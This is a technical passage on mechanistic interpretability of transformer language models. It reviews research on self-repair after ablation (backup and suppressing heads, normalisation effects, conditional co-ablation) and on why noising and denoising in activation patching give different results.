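A head can raise a logit directly, by writing to the residual stream in the direction that the output layer converts into that logit, or indirectly, by supplying information that later layers use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes by defining two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other unit keeps the value it had in the intact run. The total effect is the change when later units can respond. The damage D in the interaction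 formula is a total effect with its sign reversed.

The direct effect is easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. One takes the head's output, measures how far it points in the direction for the token in question, and divides by the scale that the model's final normalisation step used in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then define

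self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3, which would mean that the ablation also made later units work less well.

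This formula measures only a head's direct contribution to the output. A head that affects the output only through other heads has a direct effect of zero, so replacing it with a spare copy would not register as repair.

### Measurements of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, since ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on that layer. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later layer.

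In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which often lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

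The relationship was tightest for layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. But nearly all of the response to that ablation came from the MLPs, so the 92% mostly measures a reduction in suppression and is weak evidence that one attention layer takes over from another.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of the model's training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was usually incomplete. The same pattern appeared in other model families and sizes.

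The amount of repair varied widely around the average. For a given head in Pythia-410M, the repair could be far smaller than the head's direct effect on one token and far larger on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this. They also thought that circuit searches could still work despite partial repair, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would rank near the top even if their importance were greatly underestimated. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be missed.

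### How different mechanisms give the same number

The same amount of self-repair can have different causes. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a logit, and ablation removes that contribution. The table shows what might happen to the rest of the network.

| What else contributes | Its contribution, before → after | Logit, before → after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active copy | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 0 |
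| A dormant backup | 0 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A suppressing head or neuron | −0.7 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.7 |
| Many other units, rescaled by 1.05 | 14 → 14.7 | 15 → 14.7 | 0.7 |

In the last three rows, the logit falls by 0.3 instead of the fall of 1 predicted from the direct effect. Of these three, only the dormant backup is another source of the feature. The active copy is the clearest case of redundant encoding, but it produces no self-repair. This would be true even if a later unit needed only one of the two copies, as an OR gate does. The ablation would then do no damage, but the surviving copy's output would not change. A search for units that respond to an ablation can therefore miss this kind of redundancy.

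### Dormant backups

In the intact model, the output of a dormant backup head contains at most a faint copy of the feature, so this is not redundant encoding in the strict sense. The network has a second head in reserve that can compute the feature from the same input, which is closer to what neuroscientists call degeneracy.

The backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured direct contributions to the IOI margin before and after setting the three name movers to zero:

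| | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The margin would have fallen by about 2.52 logits if the rest of the model had not responded. It fell by 0.28, so the self-repair was about 2.24 logits. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, about half of the repair, although Gong and colleagues credit the backups with the repair. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution went from negative to positive. Those heads include the two negative name movers, so some of that half probably came from their suppression stopping.

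Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They moved the activations of heads 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees towards their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. On their scale, λ = 1 is the intact model, λ = 0 removes the preference for either name, and λ = −1 reverses it. A head that switches on should show no change until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to each later head's contribution:

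contribution = own + γλ

Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 fitted this line, all with negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call such heads counterweights. They conclude that the heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, did not measurably respond.

The graded response is well supported. Gong and colleagues scaled down all three name movers in steps of a quarter, and the size of the backups' outputs rose almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its intact value, with no sign of a threshold. But a negative slope against λ does not show that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. Suppose the backup and the suppressing head in the earlier table both respond in proportion to the lost signal. The backup contributes 0.7 − 0.7λ and the suppressing head contributes −0.7λ.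 Both slopes are −0.7, and only the constant term shows that the backup can supply the name when the primary head supplies nothing. Head 10.0 also has a negative slope, even though it is one of the original name movers.

Head 10.6 shows how much a head's measured response to ablation can depend on the method. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head, but they altered two name movers and measured the head's total effect, which includes how later components respond to it.

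### Suppressing heads

A negative name mover attends to the name that earlier heads have promoted and lowers its logit. If the name movers stop promoting Mary, the negative name mover has less to suppress, and its reduced output looks like repair.

A suppressing head depends on the name movers for its information about the name. When researchers replace the name movers' contribution to its input with a baseline, it attends about equally to both names. It therefore cannot replace the name movers, and its response to their ablation is not evidence of a spare copy. Measured by mutual information alone, the head would seem redundant with them, because a negative copy of the name carries the same information as a positive one and one could read the name from the head's output in the intact model.

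Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the IOI task into three parts: the change in suppressing heads, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name. Of the 0.97 logits of total repair, reduced suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. (The "compression" in the paper's subtitle means shrinking a model by rounding or deleting its weights, not compressed encoding.)

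The balance changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads' direct contributions added up to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the repair was 0.55 logits, so the ablation left the margin slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the repair was only about 0.12 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits in the intact state against 0.2 in the larger one. Most of the difference in repair comes from this suppression, but total effects alone would make it seem that the smaller model had far more spare capacity for this task. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two suppressing heads in every model, so any others in the larger models would count as part of the general response.

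They also tested whether the other heads' responses mattered by holding selected heads at their outputs from before the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but preventing the selected heads from responding increased the damage by 0.30 logits. Heads can therefore act as backups even when the net response is small, possibly because other heads change in the opposite direction. They selected 34 heads in this model and one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

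Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged rather than removed. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4-bit numbers, using deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Normalisation

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. This step is usually LayerNorm or a close variant. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a logit when nothing else responds:

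Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a small part.

Rescaling alone does not restore any information about the feature. It multiplies each logit's difference from the average logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. Rescaling is not redundant encoding, and it would happen even in a network with no backup components.

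The ratio depends on the kind of ablation. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, on 99% when it was replaced with its mean, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

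They estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% on average, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each value to between 0 and 100%, but elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair. They treat it as a rough guide. Later estimates are mostly lower. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation never repaired more than 0.21 logits, and that it added to the damage once they had ablated more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. Their intervention swaps an activation for its value on a contrasting prompt, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

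### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP neurons can suppress an earlier head's output, as negative heads do. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Like a negative head, the neuron has no independent source of the feature, so the encoding need not be redundant.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the final MLP layer's repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the neuron that responded most restored at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the most responsive neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after ablation, even though the layer as a whole raised that logit.

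This pattern arises partly because Rushing and Nanda picked the neurons with the largest responses on each token. Those responses can add up to more than the layer's total if other neurons change in the opposite direction. They suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons make small changes that largely cancel out. The responsive neurons also varied with the text, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

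Ahmad and colleagues traced individual couplings of this kind in four instruction-tuned models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to changes in those neurons, 52 of them with a negative slope. One neuron in Llama-3-8B lowered the correct verdict's score slightly in the intact model, but raised it when the researchers pushed the main neuron far enough towards the opposite verdict. The neuron may have opposed the main neuron in both cases, which would look like a rescue once the main neuron favoured the wrong answer.

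### Conditional co-ablation

To tell backups from suppressors, a researcher can ablate the responding unit as well. In the earlier table, removing the dormant backup after the primary head costs another 0.7, whereas removing the suppressing head costs nothing because its contribution is already zero. Gong and colleagues turned this comparison into a search method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then follows these steps:

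1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

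The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. The score needs no correct answers or gradients. A head that is equally important in both states scores zero. The underlying change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including interactions among three or more units.

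For n candidates, the method takes 2n + 1 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, excluding the name movers, so it needs 283 runs. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers would take 567 runs and miss the larger groups. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, the search took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

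Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to standard scores in the intact model. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, let a be the activation of a backup, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)a

The backup and an irrelevant unit both have an activation of 1. While q is 1, changing the backup's activation does not affect the output, so its gradient and single-ablation effect are both zero, as they are for the irrelevant unit. Any score computed from only these three quantities therefore gives both units the same value, even though the output depends entirely on the backup once q is 0.

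This formula is an OR gate. The backup's activation is 1 both before and after the removal, so it is an active copy that the readout does not need yet, like the copy code read by a maximum. Conditional co-ablation can therefore detect active copies that a self-repair measurement would miss, as well as heads whose output grows, but it cannot distinguish the two.

The proof does not rule out other kinds of evidence from the intact model. Real backups in the IOI circuit attend to the correct name even when they write little about it. When heads were ranked by this attention alone, a randomly chosen documented backup had a 0.96 probability of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 0.5 by chance. This measure requires knowing what the backups should attend to, whereas conditional co-ablation requires only the primary set.

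### Tests on the known backups

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941 on the same test. The best of the standard intact-model scores, a gradient-based method, reached 0.665, and single ablation reached 0.603. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers, without subtracting the candidates' original effects, gave 0.758. These scores describe the whole ranking and overstate accuracy at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

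Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disruption would make the same heads seem important by repeating the search with the wrong primary sets. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. These sets recovered the backups with an average score of only 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, and the amount of disruption cannot explain it. Normalisation cannot explain it either, because the score rose to 0.983 when they held the scale of every normalisation step at its intact value. The backups then kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of other heads became negative.

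Researchers originally labeled the backups by removing the name movers and looking for changes in direct effect, which gives an advantage to methods that also remove the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five backups from attention patterns and weak direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

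Joint removal confirms that the backups and name movers depend on each other. Removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. The drops from removing each of the eleven heads alone add up to only 0.67. But the eleven heads' direct contributions in the intact model add up to about 3.09, so the model still repairs about 1.8 logits after all the documented backups are removed. The list of backups may be incomplete, or reduced suppression may account for much of the remaining repair.

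To test whether the responses mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. Freezing the documented backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

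Freezing shows that a head contributes to the repair, but not that it is a backup. In the earlier table, holding the dormant backup at 0 causes a loss of 0.7, as does holding the suppressing head at −0.7. This may explain why, in the experiment, freezing heads chosen because their outputs varied with those of the name movers caused a loss of 1.97, more than three times the loss from freezing the documented backups, even though the chosen heads included only three of the eight backups. Another ranking, based on changes in direct effect, repeatedly selected the negative head 10.7, and freezing the heads it selected also caused a large loss. Freezing and further ablation test different things, so a claim that a head is a spare source of the feature requires evidence from both.

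The method works much less well outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested it on twelve cases in GPT-2 small, combining four kinds of primary head with three prompt formats. They compared each head's score with the damage from freezing that head on new prompts. The two rankings had an average correlation of +0.123. The correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve cases and varied by kind of primary head, from about +0.03 for duplicate-token heads to +0.20 for name movers. The comparison may explain part of this weak correlation, because freezing also detects suppressing heads, which conditional co-ablation should rank low.

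In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads that their method selected. In every model, this did more damage than when the ten were chosen at random, by an average factor of 6.7. The best gradient-based method, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9, so their method's advantage on the IOI circuit did not carry over to this test.

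### Why self-repair exists

Self-repair protects a network against ablation, which never happens in normal use. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random, so neither is necessary for self-repair. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the reason, since it rewards spare copies. Both methods could still strengthen self-repair in models that use them. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without them.

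McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, which they call natural dropout. If training occasionally breaks part of the network, a network that tolerates broken parts would have an advantage. They did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation for self-repair. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. If an early head has not moved the name, that error is still present when a later head runs, so the later head moves the name. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the layers normally share work, and would not have to arise from a need for protection.

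Some of their evidence fits this well. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also begin to move names on the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name movers receive. Some heads, such as 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, contribute less when a researcher adds their own output to their input, as if the job were already done.

But other heads contribute more under the same test. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that self-repair does not seem to occur for induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that the hypothesis applies only to some tasks, since a model may have dedicated heads for basic operations or for steps that take a lot of resources to repeat.

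Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the margin between the two names rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two larger models it peaks at the output. They propose that suppressing heads correct the overshoot in the smaller models. Those heads would then have a function in the intact network, and their response to ablation would be a side effect. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but no one has yet intervened on one to see whether the other changes.

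The by-product explanation also fits normalisation, whose repair follows from arithmetic. It is less complete for dormant backups, because it explains why a later head would act when the task has not yet been done, but not why a network would have several heads for the same task.

### Damaged inputs and damaged parts

Language models can also recover when the damage is in their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although all the training sequences were clean, the ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of its input numbers were corrupted. Fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers corrupted raised the level of corruption the model could tolerate from 40% to 90%, while accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99%.

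To find where recovery happens, Garg and Beck patched activations from clean runs into runs on corrupted sequences at chosen positions. At the first layer, patching corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect per position as patching clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position that produces the answer. The same broad shift appeared in pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the small model recovered, the cosine similarity between its internal state at the final position and the clean state stayed at about 0.95. When it failed to recover, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

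This kind of recovery relies on redundancy in the input. If one number is missing from 2, 4, 6, 8, an intact network can still infer the rule from the others. Ablation removes part of the network and leaves the input whole, so recovery requires another part that can do the same work. A model might therefore tolerate misspelled text without having a spare for any of its heads, or have many spare heads and still fail when a corruption deletes information that appears only once in the text.

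Garg and Beck combined the two kinds of damage by ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer while the input was corrupt. Accuracy stayed close to its level without the ablation. They infer that recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But they averaged the results over the choice of layer, which could hide a large effect in one layer. Heads in different layers could also still be compensating for each other, which could be tested by removing heads from several layers at once.

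## What activation patching measures

Activation patching replaces a model's activations with those from a run on a related prompt, so it tests only what differs between the two prompts. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests finding where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome by patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre. Both prompts are in English and have a location as the answer, so the patch should not change those properties.

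A researcher can patch in either direction, and the same unit can have a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other. Redundant copies of a feature cause this difference, but so do several arrangements that involve no copies.

### Noising and denoising

Noising corrupts one unit in a run on the clean prompt to test whether that unit is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising restores one unit in a run on the corrupted prompt to test whether that unit is enough to bring the behaviour back.

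Suppose units A and B feed an output that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Gate | Only A clean | Only B clean | Denoising effect of A | Noising effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the OR gate, corrupting either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still clean. Noising therefore misses both units, while denoising finds both. With the AND gate, restoring either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both units and noising finds them.

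A greedy search tests units in turn and leaves a patch in place if the output hardly changes. With the OR gate, it therefore discards whichever unit it tests first and keeps the other. Chen and colleagues measured this instability by repeating circuit searches with 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two circuits found by noising alone differed by about 22 more connections than two found by combining both directions. With a method that learns which connections to mask, the gap was about 90. Removing the combined circuits also hurt task performance more, although they reproduced the model's output no better when run alone.

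Denoising can also miss earlier parts of a circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects everything that came before it. A successful restoration at a late unit therefore does not show whether one path or several led to it.

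### The interaction inside a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the gap between the two directions from four runs. Let Y(r, u) be the score when the unit takes its activation from run u and everything that bypasses the unit comes from run r, where 1 stands for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

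noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

The denoising effect is also called the pure indirect effect, because only the unit's own output departs from the corrupted run. Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves the mediated interaction:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Therefore

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any network. It matters because most researchers rank units by their noising effects and treat each effect as the unit's own contribution, but the effect also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The terminology can also mislead, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect", while Judea Pearl's original definition of that term corresponds to denoising.

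The mediated interaction is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate, the reverse of the signs in the interaction formula for joint removals. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also calculate interactions between two patched units, but with the same sign as the removal formula, so a pair joined by an OR gate scores +1. Below, "pairwise interaction" means the interaction between two patched units, with this sign.

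### Why transformers produce interactions

Each unit only adds its output to the residual stream, so information in the stream can bypass any unit. Attention heads in the same layer also work in parallel. Patching a unit changes one term in the sum, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum, so the patch's effect depends on the other terms.

The interaction is zero if the later computation is additive. If Y(r, u) = g(r) + f(u), patching in either direction gives an effect of f(1) − f(0), whatever the rest of the network contributes. If Y(r, u) = r × u, the unit has an effect only when the rest of the network is clean, and the interaction is 1.

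For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the unit's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero. If both changes halve and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to a quarter, while the unit's pure effect falls by only about half. Similar prompts therefore tend to bring noising and denoising closer together.

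Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction by gradually moving the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly linearly, as the formula predicts when only δ_M changes and the curvature is fairly constant.

The later computation includes the score. Suppose there are two possible answers, the unit adds 2 to the margin between their logits, and the rest of the network adds 4. On the logit scale, restoring the unit alone and corrupting it alone each change the margin by 2, so the interaction is zero. On the probability scale, restoring the unit raises the right answer from 50% to 88%, but corrupting it lowers the answer only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The unit looks as if it has a backup only because the probability was already close to its maximum.

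### How the choice of prompts changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by noising and by denoising, and compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small they found:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
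| IOI | Three different new names, so that none repeats | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. These figures cover all heads, so they partly reflect reordering among heads that have almost no effect in either direction.

Similarity between prompts explains only part of the result. A gender-bias task scored only 0.603, even though the prompts in its original study differ by one pronoun and Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe them as very close. The two IOI rows compare the same model on the same task, but they differ in more than the distance between prompts. When the names change places, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition can behave much the same way in both runs. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 in the noising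 ranking, whereas one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

If a backup unit has the same activation on both prompts, patching it has no effect in either direction. Noising and denoising can therefore agree on similar prompts because both miss the same units. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow changes to the prompt to find what a unit tracks, and a wide range of prompts to check that a circuit is complete.

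*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping in similar tokens, partly because other corruptions may push a model into unusual behaviour. But it tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising open, so following its recommendation does not guarantee that denoising and noising results will agree.

Compiled transformers are an extreme case of agreement. Tracr is a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights, and researchers use its output to test methods for finding circuits because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction for any unit or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr gives each variable its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of other variables, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually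 add. A method can do well on most of these programs without being tested on backups or on two features that share a direction, so its score is little evidence of how well it will handle either in a trained model.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three different new names, and the score was the difference between the logits for the two original names.

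| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

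Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd of 144 by noising, because corrupting it improves the margin slightly. Denoising instead underrates the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising, at 19th. Restoring one of these heads has little effect while the heads that would use its signal are still running on a prompt with no repetition.

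Backup heads probably account for some of the large negative interaction for head 9.9, because they can copy Mary from the clean prompt but not from a corrupted prompt that never mentions her. But suppression would have the same effect, so the interaction alone doesn't show that other heads hold copies of the name. Negative name movers can probably offset head 9.9 only in the clean run, where the name it promotes appears in the prompt. Consistent with this, head 10.7 stopped lowering the margin once all three name movers were patched, and its noising effect changed from −1.249 to +0.27.

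Patching heads in pairs shows which other heads a given head depends on. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect repetition had negative interactions, as expected if one feeds the other. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. The largest, +0.630, was between heads 8.6 and 10.7. Head 10.7 does harm that depends on head 8.6, so corrupting head 10.7 brings a large benefit only while head 8.6 is intact. Corrupting both heads therefore does more-than-additive damage even though neither is a spare for the other, so such damage is not sufficient evidence of redundancy.

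The evidence for overlap is stronger when both units help. In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, an interaction of +0.216. A simple chain would have produced a negative value. The result held with two kinds of replacement, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two layers partly compensate for each other.

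Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Patching all 144 heads lowered the IOI margin by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched. Those heads therefore push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is patched. A test that removes everything outside a circuit measures only the first effect.

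### The disagreement over backups

If a backup takes over from the name movers, corrupting it should do more damage once they are gone. Of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups, only four behave like name movers: 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the three name movers changed the noising effect of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 by less than 0.02. Yet Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group took over much of the work. The experiments differ in several ways:

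| | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activations from a matching prompt with three new names | Zeros |
| Main measure | Change in the margin between two names | Size of the change across the whole vocabulary |
| Other measures | Interactions between particular heads | Direct contributions, margin, and freezing heads |
| Main result for backups | Three of the four name-mover-like heads barely change | The group's direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 |

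The results conflict less than they appear to, because a group can respond strongly even if some of its members do not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own figures show that the group responded, since the noising effect of the eight backups rose by an average of 0.13 after they patched the name movers. In the closest comparison from Gong and colleagues, the average margin lost by removing one backup rose by only 0.056, from 0.046 to 0.102.

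About four-fifths of the increase that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured came from heads 11.2 and 10.2, neither of which behaves like a name mover. Head 10.2 attends equally to both names. Head 11.2 normally favours the wrong name, and its effect went from −0.36 to +0.24, so more than half of its increase came from no longer favouring the wrong name.

The result for head 9.0 is also uninformative about recruitment. Head 9.0 runs in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so removing any of them cannot change its output, only how later layers use it. The lack of response from heads 10.1 and 10.10 is harder to explain.

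The choice of replacement may be one reason. A zeroed name mover writes nothing, whereas a patched one may write a different name. If a backup acts when no name has yet been promoted, zeroing would trigger it but patching might not. Such behaviour would fit the iterative inference hypothesis. Zeroing can also cause more repair through normalisation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with resampled activations and identified the documented backups about as well as before (0.961 against 0.941). But they drew those activations from random positions in ordinary IOI prompts, rather than from matching prompts without a repeated name.

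The choice of measure may be another reason. Gong and colleagues report that less than 1% of the squared size of each backup head's effect lay along the direction that separates the two names. A head could therefore rank highly for its effect on the whole vocabulary but barely change the margin between the two names.

Researchers could settle the question by testing heads 10.1 and 10.10 individually, using both replacements on the same prompts. They would need to record each head's direct contribution, its effect on the margin and its effect on the whole vocabulary, with the normalisation scale held fixed. If the heads' contributions grew only under zero ablation, the choice of replacement would explain the disagreement. If their direct contributions grew under both replacements but their effects on the margin did not, the choice of measure would explain it. If nothing grew under either replacement,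 the group's response must come from other heads.

### Reading a pair of scores

The gap between noising and denoising shows how a unit's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not how the network encodes the feature. The copy and triangle codes can each produce a negative, zero or positive interaction. All scores in the table are for neuron 1, and the clean input is x = 1 for the copy code and green for the triangle code.

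| Code and score | Corrupted input | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, maximum | x = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Triangle, chance of answering "green" | No colour | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Copy, average | x = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Triangle, strength of the green readout | No colour | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Copy, 1 if the average exceeds 3/4 | x = 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
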